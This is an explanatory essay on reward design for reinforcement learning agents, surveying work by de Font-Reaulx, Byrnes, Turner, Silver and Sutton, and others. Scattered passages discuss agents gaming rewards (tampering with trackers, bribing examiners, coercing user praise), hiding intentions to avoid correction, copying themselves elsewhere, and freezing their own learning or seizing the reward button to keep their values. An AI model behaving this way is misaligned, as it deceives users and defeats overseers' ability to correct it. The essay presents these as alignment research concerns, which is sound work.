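Inverse reward design treats a whole reward function as a single piece of evidence. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), a set of symposium slides mainly about humans and other animals, Paul de Font-Reaulx of the University of Michigan applies a similar idea to every reward an agent receives. In standard reinforcement learning, the same number both teaches the agent and is what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx separates these roles. On his account, reward signals only teach the agent, by giving it evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, which is what the agent tries to maximise.

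He compares this with seeing. The brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the light. Similarly, an animal uses the pleasure of eating to estimate how good food is. An animal that stimulated its own reward signal would be creating misleading evidence, like someone who paints a distant view on a wall and then tries to walk into it.

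De Font-Reaulx prefers this to two other accounts of reward in natural agents. If reward is just the innate signal from food, sex or injury, the ideal life is pressing a button that produces the signal. If reward is achieving goals the agent has acquired, such as proving a theorem, a separate explanation is needed for how the agent learned those goals.

His account also gives a condition for when ordinary learning works. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate V(s) of how good each situation s is. After moving to s′ and receiving reward r, it adjusts V(s) by

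δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

which is the gap between what it found and what it expected. In a simple setting where the agent keeps a separate estimate for each situation, the estimates still converge on true long-term value if r is only noisy evidence, provided its errors average out to zero for each kind of event. For example, an overseer who pays 0 or 2 at random for a diamond worth 1 does no lasting harm. One who always overpays for glass does. De Font-Reaulx's own example is an animal whose real target is healthy eating but whose reward signal is sugar, and which therefore never converges on the right values.

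This standard is looser than the same-ranking standard, since it allows individual rewards to be wrong. But it does not by itself stop an artificial agent from manipulating its own rewards. To prevent that, the agent must represent basic value separately from the reward signal and recognise a manufactured signal as bad evidence, and the adjustment rule above does neither.

### Asking instead of guessing

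An agent or designer that is uncertain about the goal can also ask questions about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be an important use of their method. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) describes a procedure that uses questions to set the weights before training starts.

One way to build a reward function is to start by listing everything the designer wants and asking why each item matters, until the answers are objectives that matter for their own sake. The next steps are to replace each of these objectives with something measurable and use a diagram of causes and effects to remove redundant measures at the lowest cost. The remaining measures become the terms of a linear reward function, and only their weights are still unknown.

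To find the weights, the procedure generates questions about which of two hypothetical outcomes is better. Each answer rules out the weights that would give the other answer, which shrinks the region of possible weights. The procedure picks questions that cut the remaining region roughly in half.

With two terms, such as journey time and cost, only the exchange rate between them matters. Suppose an hour of a passenger's time is worth somewhere between $0 and $60. Asking whether they would pay $10 to save 20 minutes tests whether an hour is worth more than $30 to them. Six such questions, each halving the range, narrow it to less than a dollar. With n terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ is n times the size of the starting region divided by the error the designer will tolerate. Because of the logarithm, reducing that error to a tenth adds a number of questions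 proportional to n instead of multiplying the total by ten.

No question contradicts what earlier answers have settled, but this guarantee assumes the answers are right. The region of possible weights only shrinks, so one wrong answer can permanently remove the true weights. The questions also can't reveal a missing term. If nobody listed lava, the procedure will produce precise weights for grass and dirt but none for lava.

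### Means mistaken for ends

Shi and Knox give "avoid traffic" as an example of an objective about which a designer should ask "why?", since drivers usually avoid traffic to save time. A designer who doesn't ask rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that even a slight mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

Its model has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward. From there it can try to move to an instrumental state, but each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step in the instrumental state, and it can stay there or move on to the terminal goal. The terminal goal gives a large reward M and then sends the agent back to the common state. Performance is the agent's long-run average reward per step.

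With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, the right policy always moves on from the instrumental state. One cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for being in the instrumental state, because good things tend to follow from it. An agent that stays there collects 5 per step, while one that completes the cycle collects about 1.03. The agent therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step forever, the lowest possible average.

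To measure how slight the mistake can be, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* defines a proxy reward that mixes the true reward r with the value V* of each state, meaning how much future reward a state leads to under the best policy:

proxy = (1 − β)r + βV*

This β is unrelated to the designer's skill in inverse reward design. The main theorem shows that for any fixed share β above zero, the agent gets stuck in the instrumental state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 2% is enough.

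Human feedback can produce much larger shares. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a promising position. Standard reward learning assumes they compare only the rewards within the clips. Under one model of such choices, with unlimited comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. The agent then gets stuck in the instrumental state whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01.

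This problem comes from repeatedly rewarding the agent for the value itself. Potential-based shaping avoids it by rewarding only changes in value.

The theorem covers only the three-state model, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* identifies two features that could cause the same problem elsewhere: the agent can't return often to the states that matter most, and it can return often to promising states that are worth little in themselves. Both features appear in an earlier experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. A hypothetical AI therapist could behave similarly. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often practise resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the therapist's reward comes from judgements of good sessions, it may get the most reward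 by repeating the one-minute exercise, because a cured patient stops coming.

### How much a capable agent needs to know

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that errors become more dangerous as agents become more capable. It considers agents that maximise a fixed reward based only on outcomes, and defines catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor. The second is the best expected result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants. The paper assumes the second is far worse, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary target. Expected performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

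Let t be this threshold and p the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Let q be the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of its results. To stay above the threshold, the proxy reward must carry at least

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. The bracket grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may find that its first good outcome is impossible, so the designer has to supply alternatives, and about 1/p of them are necessary.

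If t is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gets a far larger figure for an agent that maintains company software. It assumes that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer needs millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket depends on how rare good outcomes are, and a long description doesn't make an outcome rare. The terabytes belong in the bound only if good outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes that much information, and nobody has measured how rare they are.

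The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension lets groups of outcomes share a value, but still assumes that the groups are unrelated. People's preferences have more structure than this, which should reduce how much a designer has to specify. The paper leaves richer kinds of generalisation to future work.

The paper's other main result is more encouraging. With almost any amount of information about the true reward, an agent can do better than an uninformed policy by optimising some proxy up to some limit. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that limit.

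### A goal that a user will set later

If the owner won't choose a gem until tomorrow, there is nothing for the agent to infer today, but it can still avoid making tomorrow's request harder to fulfil. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) adds a reward for this to the reward for the current task. Each possible next task counts for γᴺ if the agent would need at least N more steps to complete it from its current state, and for 0 if the agent can't complete it. The extra reward is based on the average over all possible tasks.

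In the corridor, suppose the agent can't put a gem back after taking it. Tomorrow the owner is equally likely to ask for the diamond, for the glass gem, or for both to stay where they are. With γ at 0.9, the scores are:

| Where the agent waits | Diamond | Glass gem | Leave both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Square 4 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Square 5, having taken the diamond | 1 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.55 |

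The agent does best by waiting, which none of the earlier schedules rewarded. The tiny advantage of square 4 is a side effect of discounting. But this result depends on which tasks the designer lists. If the designer forgets to include the possibility that the owner wants both gems left alone, square 5 scores 0.83 and square 3 only 0.81, so the agent takes the diamond.

Rewarding future options can also encourage interference. If a cleaner is about to remove the glass gem, the agent could block the cleaner to keep its score up. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the agent's situation with a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. The agent then gets no reward for preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In their gridworld tests, this method avoided side effects better than a penalty for irreversible actions.

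The agent also needs rewards for carrying out the request when it comes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) suggest adapting the reward to each user. They criticise rewards from human raters who judge an action before seeing what it leads to, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's consequences in the world. For example, a cake's taste rating is grounded if it comes from someone who ate the cake rather than from an expert who only read the recipe.

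Silver and Sutton sketch one possible approach, in which a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and these reports are used to adjust how the network chooses and combines its measurements. Optimisation therefore happens at two levels. The agent maximises the current combination of measurements, and that combination is adjusted with the aim of maximising user satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning, and that the adjustments would correct any misalignment.

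Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a reward based on measurements and user feedback would fail. An agent rewarded for step counts could attach the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise without end. An agent rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding satisfaction reports wouldn't solve this, because the agent could force the user to give good ones.

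He then considers the two-level version, in which the network can adjust the weights on, say, 100 measurements. If every setting of those weights rewards some dangerous behaviour, the space of settings is what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit", and a clever method for choosing a setting won't help.

Engineers deal with bad reward functions by watching what the agent does, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction, because it would then hide its intentions to avoid being corrected. He adds that an agent judges new plans by its learned estimate of future reward and receives the actual reward only after acting. If the plan was to copy itself to another computer, the correction would come too late. Limiting rewards to short-term results might reduce the danger,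 but it would remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Silver had discussed a similar worry on a DeepMind podcast, suggesting that a system that understood human distress would change course before covering the world in paperclips, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that if signs of distress lower the reward, the agent can gain by suppressing the signs. Sutton answered Byrnes on X, and Byrnes responded there. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build extremely capable systems, which would also produce tools for alignment.

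The two-level argument depends on the claim that every setting is dangerous, which Byrnes supports with examples rather than a proof. If some settings were safe, user feedback might lead to them. His point about forced feedback doesn't depend on that claim. Silver and Sutton note that one could regard human feedback as the agent's single overall reward. An agent that maximises feedback has a reason to control it. An agent that treats feedback as evidence about what the user wants has less reason to, since forced praise is not evidence of what the user wants. This works only if the agent has an accurate model of how people come to give praise, because an agent that took all praise as sincere would still gain by forcing it.

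The correct reward schedule for a future request scores the agent by what the user will want. Satisfaction reports and exam results are useful only as evidence of what that will be.

### A goal that its owners have not settled

The two heirs who own the gems present a harder problem. One is inclined to sell the diamond, the other wants to keep everything as it was, and neither has thought about it for long. An agent using inverse reward design would try to infer the true weights of their reward functions, but those weights may not exist yet. De Font-Reaulx imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and whose behaviour we could fully explain even if nothing in the world were holy. Similarly, an agent could keep updating its estimate of what the heirs want even if there is no fact about what they want for the estimate to match.

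An unsettled goal leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, so it violates the completeness axiom in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and no reward function can express it exactly. If the agent can follow any policy and the goals the heirs could end up with rank policies differently, a theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that every schedule conflicts with at least one of those goals, unless it scores every policy the same, which would make it useless.

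It can still respect whatever the candidates agree on. If the designer gives each candidate goal a positive weight and adds up the scores, the schedule will always prefer one policy to another when every candidate does. For example, suppose the heirs might decide to sell the diamond, sell the glass gem or keep both:

| What the agent does | Sell the diamond | Sell the glass gem | Keep both |
|---|---|---|---|
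| Sells the diamond | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sells the glass gem | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves both alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smashes both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Smashing the gems comes last under any positive weights. The order of the other three outcomes depends only on the weights, and until the heirs decide, nothing singles out one choice of weights as correct. A schedule can still be correct or incorrect, but many are correct, so the designer has to choose among them on other grounds. Byrnes makes a similar distinction about alignment in general. He says that people's intentions can be confused or contradictory, but an AI system waiting for a chance to murder its users is misaligned by any standard.

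In the table, leaving the gems alone is a final outcome. But if the heirs will eventually decide and the agent can then carry out their decision, waiting is almost as good as immediate success under every candidate goal. Uncertainty about the goal is then a fairly clear reason to leave the gems alone for now, at least when delay does little harm.

The agent may also influence the heirs' decision. If its reward depends on how satisfied they are in the end, it could persuade them to want whatever is easiest to provide. Persuading a user with a fixed preference this way would produce a result that conflicts with that preference, but the heirs have no earlier preference. A correct schedule must therefore also give the agent no reward for steering the decision, so someone has to specify what counts as the heirs deciding for themselves.

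### A wish only for a certain kind of agent

A designer may have no view about what should happen in the corridor, and want training there only to produce an agent that values diamonds. The designer then can't judge whether the rewards label the agent's behaviour accurately, because they have no ranking of that behaviour to compare the rewards with. They can still ask whether the schedule will instil the right values.

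Byrnes defines the technical problem of alignment as the question of what code and training environments a designer should choose if they want an agent to care about something for its own sake. In this sense, a reward schedule is correct if it leads the agent to care about that thing. Whether it does is a matter of cause and effect, like whether a diet will lower someone's blood pressure. Several quite different schedules might succeed.

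The designer could try to recover a labelling standard by scoring each action by how closely it matches what the desired kind of agent would do, but a different kind of agent may do the same things. Byrnes expects a powerful agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning to behave kindly while that is useful, without caring about anyone. He exempts current language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. If he is right about the other agents, a schedule could reward every kind act and penalise every cruel one without ever selecting against an agent that only pretends to care.

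Byrnes nevertheless thinks that a schedule for producing a highly capable and compassionate agent probably exists, because human brains also learn from rewards and some people are both. He says nobody yet has a schedule that there is strong reason to trust.

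## Judging a schedule by the values it produces

A designer who cares only about the finished agent can treat the reward function as one more setting to adjust, like the size of the network. The best reward function is then whichever one produces the best agent. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, write this standard as

R* ∈ argmax S(L(E, R), I)

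where the maximum is over every reward function R that the designer could use. I is an instruction that describes the intended behaviour, and E is the environment. L is the learning algorithm, which takes an environment and a reward function and returns a trained policy. S scores how well that policy's behaviour follows the instruction. R* is any reward function whose policy gets the highest score.

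A reward function R is correct if its agent behaves best, even if R looks nothing like the instruction, because the formula doesn't compare R with I directly. A reward function that labels every action accurately is still wrong if the agent can't learn from it. In the corridor of five thousand squares, Schedule A is accurate for the objective of reaching the diamond, but an agent that starts by moving at random may never collect the reward. A version of Schedule B that also penalizes steps away from the diamond could easily produce a better agent.

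### The optimal reward problem

The standard predates this notation. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which rewards evolution should build into an animal. Evolution favours animals with high fitness, but an animal learns from things like food and pain. They defined the optimal reward function as the one, from a given set, that gives a particular agent the highest average fitness across a range of environments when the agent learns from it throughout its life.

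In one of their experiments, a simulated agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. A meal satisfied it for a single step, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave these rewards:

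| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Water doesn't directly add to fitness, but this reward function gives a hungry agent 0.04 less reward per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best one based only on fitness also penalised thirst in a hungry agent. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough. The simplest choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect that without negative rewards the agent had too little incentive to explore.

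A companion experiment put food in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box mildly rewarding in itself, so the agent spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes and was ready when food appeared. Nothing it did in the first half added to its fitness score. A designer who uses Schedule A as early practice for a diamond-making machine is similarly hoping that behavior with no immediate value will help later.

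Sorg and colleagues replaced evolution with a human designer in their experiments with worm-hunting birds. Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), is about the designer's choice of reward. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, puts a search for good policies inside the search for good rewards. Lee and colleagues credit the 2009 paper for their definition, which replaces fitness with a score for following instructions.

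### Why the right reward depends on the learner

Because L appears in the formula, changing the learning algorithm can change which reward function is correct. One of the birds studied by Sorg and colleagues lived in a grid with a dark room in the middle, whose two squares it couldn't tell apart. With a reward of 1 per worm, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model of the world predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate about 0.014 worms per step. Sorg and colleagues then found a reward function that penalised the bird for going where its predictions had been poor. With this reward, the bird took the longer route around the room and ate about 0.090 worms per step, almost exactly as many as the best possible bird that avoids the room. The penalty compensates for the bird's inability to tell the two dark squares apart, so a bird that could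 distinguish them wouldn't need it.

The best reward can also change while the agent learns. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) works through a case in which the designer recalculates the rewards after each change of policy. The agent has three actions and starts by choosing among them at random. The designer first gives the worst action the lowest possible reward and the other two the highest. Once the agent drops the worst action, the designer penalises the second-best too, leaving only the best one unpenalised. The first set of rewards is inaccurate because it scores the best and second-best actions equally, but it is the right set for an agent at that stage.

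A designer who judges rewards by their results also needs a rule for ties. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) considers a designer who wants to change the original reward function as little as possible while getting the agent to adopt any one of a set of approved policies. It assumes that if several policies earn equally high returns, the agent picks the worst of them. Without this assumption, a designer could claim success with a reward function that is always zero, because it makes every policy optimal, including the approved ones.

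In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how much a reward function's success depends on the learner. On the grid with food and water, they tested 5,196 reward functions with several combinations of learning algorithm, learning rate and discount. For each combination, they ranked the reward functions by how long the trained agents went without hunger. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across combinations, and some reward functions that did well with one combination did badly with another.

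They also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the same task. Of these experts, 68% fitted their rewards too closely to their chosen algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. The experts tended to judge how good each action was in its situation, and overlooked that the agent would add up the rewards.

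The 53% made a mistake by the standard of accurate labelling, but by the formula of Lee and colleagues they did so only if the agents they trained behaved badly. Their reward functions are fragile either way, because a better learning algorithm could bring the agent closer to the unintended policy that earns the most reward.

### What the score measures

Lee and colleagues automate the search for R*. A vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each one. The model then examines videos of the results, describes what went wrong and revises the best reward function for the next round. An earlier system, Eureka, uses a similar loop but relies on numerical statistics instead of videos.

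One instruction tells a simulated humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact, but Eureka's robot threw the package. Across four whole-body tasks like this one, the new system scored 0.70 out of 1 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for handwritten rewards. It completed 42% of the tasks, slightly fewer than Eureka. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the two automated systems were close, with scores of 0.95 and 0.87.

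The package results show why it matters what S measures. Within two rounds, the new system had trained a robot that always got the package to the target, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso and scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68. If S had measured only delivery, the search would have had nothing to improve after the first two rounds.

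S also has limits. GPT-4.1, a language model, produced the scores by rating videos, and GPT-5, from the same developer, guided the search, so the evaluation could miss errors that both models make. More importantly, S measures behaviour in the simulator where the robot trained, where a robot that values gentle handling could get the same score as one that values firm contact with its hands. To judge whether a schedule has instilled the intended values, a designer needs a score that covers situations where rival values would lead to different behaviour.

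The search also takes a lot of compute, because each candidate reward function requires a full training run. Trying them all is unsafe if the wrong one could produce a dangerous agent. The designer would rather predict what L will do with a given R, which requires looking more closely at how rewards change an agent.

### One step of learning

Many agents learn by a *policy gradient* method, which changes a policy's parameters directly to make rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest such method, REINFORCE, the update is

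θ ← θ + αG∇log π(a | s)

Here θ are the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate, and G is the return that followed the action. The term π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

For example, suppose an agent chooses once between left and right. It has one parameter for each action, both start at 0, and the probability of right is

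e^right / (e^left + e^right)

so each action begins with a probability of 0.50. The agent happens to choose right and receives a reward of 1. For the chosen action, the gradient is 1 minus its probability, which is 0.5. For the other action, it is minus that action's probability, or −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the parameters become 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left, and the probability of right rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the agent chooses right again and receives another reward of 1, the probability rises to 0.82.

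In this calculation, the reward only sets the size and direction of the change. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88 in one step, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27. After the update, the agent is more likely to go right, but its parameters do not store the reward itself.

An update can make one action more likely even when the rewards label both as equally good. In the same calculation, if both actions earn a reward of 1, the first update still raises the tried action's probability to 0.73. Over many independent runs these changes average out, but a single agent can drift towards its early choices. Most practical methods reduce this effect by subtracting the agent's usual reward, so that only better-than-usual results strengthen an action.

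### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner starts from updates like these and draws a conclusion about how designers should choose rewards. His argument has four steps:

1. Reward affects an agent in training by changing its parameters.
2. Many such changes build up dispositions, and these depend on what the agent was perceiving and computing when it earned the reward.
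3. An agent steered by these dispositions need not care about reward itself.
4. Designers should therefore choose rewards for the dispositions they will build, and the rewards need not resemble the goal.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He thinks few trained agents will be like this. He suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" makes it seem obvious that an agent would want it.

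His main example is a robot that gets a reward when a person presses a button. The person presses it whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is mostly processing rubbish, bins and its own movements, so the updates strengthen tendencies such as grabbing rubbish that comes into view. The robot may later learn that the button causes updates. But it has no tendency to seek updates, so this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button.

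Turner sees no reason to single out reward from everything else that accompanied the robot's success. The robot could have started out by thinking "this will earn a reward", and training would then have strengthened that thought. But if it trained in a blue room, it could equally have started out by thinking "this will lead to a blue wall".

The second step of the argument is less secure than it first appeared. Turner originally wrote that in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this as not true in general, and he now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The original claim can fail when an agent explores by chance. If a network strongly favours left but the agent happens to go right and earns a reward, there may be no computation favouring right to reinforce. The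 update can still make right more likely by weakening whatever favoured left.

After the correction, we can't infer that a robot will come to value tidying just because its network was processing rubbish when the reward arrived. Different changes inside the network could produce the same change in behaviour. Turner gives a reason to expect some continuity, which is that updates probably build on concepts a network already has. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves can easily learn to run from large furry animals after a bear frightens it. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how particular networks learn and doesn't follow from the formula.

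### Rewards that don't resemble the goal

A reward can be useful without matching the final goal. Turner compares rewards to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws off the ground, because this leads towards standing. Potential-based shaping would let the trainer reward progress without changing which behaviour earns the most reward, but the trainer doesn't need that guarantee because they can stop giving treats for lifted paws later.

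David Udell makes a similar point about raising children. Parents can encourage behaviour in a child that they wouldn't want an adult to perfect, because the child will grow out of it. They don't need to choose only incentives that would still be good if a genius fully exploited them.

The environment can reinforce behavior that people usually expect the reward function to specify. In an online dialogue, Lang, Pope and Grietzer discuss an agent that earns rewards for winning a partly cooperative board game. The other players are people who only cooperate with an agent that is nice to them, so only nice agents win. Quintin Pope points out that changing the reward from "win" to "win and be nice" would make no difference, because every winning agent already meets both conditions. The designer's label for the reward has no effect on the agent. The updates depend on the reward function and the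 environment together, and on what the agent tries, since it never receives a reward for something it hasn't done.

This makes it harder to judge a reward schedule by reading it. It also gives a cautious designer a reason to keep rewards close to the goal. If nobody can yet predict which dispositions an unusual schedule will produce, resemblance to the goal is at least some guide, though not a guarantee.

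### Against outer and inner alignment

Turner's criticism of the distinction between outer and inner alignment follows from this view. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he objects to the plan of finding an objective that captures what people want, training an agent on it, and getting the agent to care only about that objective.

Suppose the objective is a very intelligent person's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. An agent that cares only about this estimate doesn't care about diamonds. If it can find a plan that the person greatly overrates, it will prefer that plan to one that produces more diamonds. Turner is 95% confident that objectives of this kind will contain errors that a very capable agent can exploit. The designer would therefore need an evaluator that can withstand an agent trying to fool it. An agent that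 cares about diamonds has no reason to fool the evaluator, and Turner thinks designers should try to build that agent directly.

Turner also says that rewards need not be right at every stage of training. An extremely capable agent could secretly set its own learning rate to zero, and later rewards would then have no effect. He concludes that designers should concentrate on the early and middle parts of training, when they can also inspect the agent more easily.

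Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, takes a more moderate view. He likens the idea that training optimises an agent for reward to Newtonian mechanics, and the detailed account of updates to quantum mechanics. The detailed account is more accurate but harder to reason with. On this view, researchers can keep talking about outer and inner alignment as long as they remember that this framing is an approximation. Turner objects that many of them don't treat it as an approximation.

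Paul Christiano, whose description of the plan Turner quotes, also doesn't expect to be able to classify every problem with an AI system as outer or inner. He uses the terms mostly for strategies that begin by finding a good objective, so Turner's criticism is strongest against those strategies. The underlying problem is still hard, and Turner himself says the hard part is working out how rewards turn into values.

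### Objections to Turner's argument

In September 2023, Turner added a note that *Reward is not the optimization target* is about *model-free* policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. A model-free method adjusts actions without predicting their consequences. A *model-based* agent predicts the consequences of its actions and compares plans. If it compares them by expected reward, it pursues reward by design, as the worm-hunting birds did. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also search for moves that lead to a win, which is what their reward measures.

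Turner accepts that some agents pursue reward. His example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, which he says would seize control of its reward signal. He doesn't think real training produces anything close to it. He also points out that the theorems that guarantee an agent will find the best policy assume it has tried everything often enough. Real agents may never discover the most rewarding thing they could do because they don't explore this way, just as people don't have to try every drug.

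Many model-based designs fall somewhere in between, because the agent compares plans using a learned estimate of future reward. Such an agent can plan ahead and still turn down reward. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would be highly rewarding, but they decide using their learned estimate, which counts against it.

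Another objection is that a model-free method can train a network whose behaviour follows changes in reward. Suppose the left of two doors gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A network with no memory learns to choose the left door, and keeps choosing it if the rewards swap after training. If the same method trains a network that receives a record of its past rewards, and the rewards swap often during training, that network can learn to change doors after a few failures, even once its parameters are fixed.

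This limits the third step of the argument by showing that a model-free method doesn't rule out reward-seeking. But the second network learned to follow rewards because its inputs included them and its environment kept changing. That supports the fourth step, which is that designers should work out what a whole training arrangement will produce.

A more general objection is that training keeps whatever earns more reward, so it may eventually favour agents that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success and still produced people who care about many other things. He adds that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, as with the red object at the goal.

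That reply holds only if the reward and the goal always coincide. Suppose that in 5 of 100 episodes in the corridor, the overseer mistakes the glass for the diamond. An agent that always takes the diamond earns 95, while one that predicts the overseer's decision can earn 100. Varied training could also favor reward-seeking. Turner acknowledges that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, each task strengthens its own narrow skills, while both could strengthen a tendency to seek reward.

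Turner, however, expects other values to form first, and thinks the agent would then protect them. An agent that cares about clearing up rubbish would realise that pressing the reward button could make it care about the button, so it would not press it. To foresee this change, the agent must understand its own training well enough, and Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until it does. Even then, the agent might not be safe. Pope thinks it would probably want to control the button to stop anyone from changing its values.

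Some readers who agree with Turner prefer a narrower claim, that training an agent with current reinforcement learning methods doesn't guarantee that it will try to maximise reward. They also note that researchers choose among algorithms partly by how much reward the resulting agents earn, so there is pressure towards high reward even if no individual network seeks it. A stronger criticism is that Turner's claims about current systems don't carry over to the more capable agents that people worry about, which are likely to plan ahead. Turner's wording varies in strength. He says that reward "probably" won't be an agent's main target, but also that seeking reward was never a likely problem without a specific story about how the tendency would form. The first statement fits his evidence better. (Telling a reward-seeker from an agent with other values takes tests outside ordinary training.)

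### The argument from human values

Turner and Pope also use humans as an example. The human brain has circuits that respond to things like sugar and pain, and these responses shape a person's values through learning. Yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't getting more of anything those circuits reward. Turner infers that earlier rewards built values such as loyalty and patriotism, which then guided the soldier on their own. In terms of inner and outer alignment, these values are inner alignment failures because they don't match the rewards that produced them.

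Unlike the comparison with evolution, this argument concerns how one person learns from the brain's rewards over a lifetime, whatever process built the brain. Pope concludes that if human values come from inner alignment failures, and humans are the only known source of human values, then researchers should find out which failures lead to which values and arrange for one that leads to good values, rather than try to rule such failures out.

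Turner also describes a 1986 case report of a woman who could control the current to an electrode in her thalamus, implanted for chronic pain. She found the stimulation so pleasurable that she spent whole days on it and neglected her family and her health. Turner argues that the brain's reward circuitry is unsafe to maximise, so good human lives can't depend on maximising it. But the case also shows that a person can become a reward-seeker after finding a direct route to reward. Turner grants that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake, and he suspects that most people, if they had to choose, would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

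The argument shows that learning from rewards can produce values that the rewards don't describe, but it is weaker as a guide to building machines. Whatever values the brain's rewards had produced, we would now call them human values, so it isn't surprising that the process gave people values that suit people. We still need to explain why so many people care about others when they have nothing to gain. Some people don't, even though they also learn from rewards. Leon Lang, who proposed the board game example as a devil's advocate, also doubted it, because powerful people often lose much of their morality. If kindness depends on needing other people's cooperation, it might not survive in an agent that no longer needs it.

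### Byrnes and reward function design

Researchers also disagree about what the brain's rewards contain. Turner and Pope emphasise how little these rewards resemble human values. Byrnes thinks that some of them are fairly specific social instincts, which would make human compassion less of a lucky accident. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he called for researchers to study this question.

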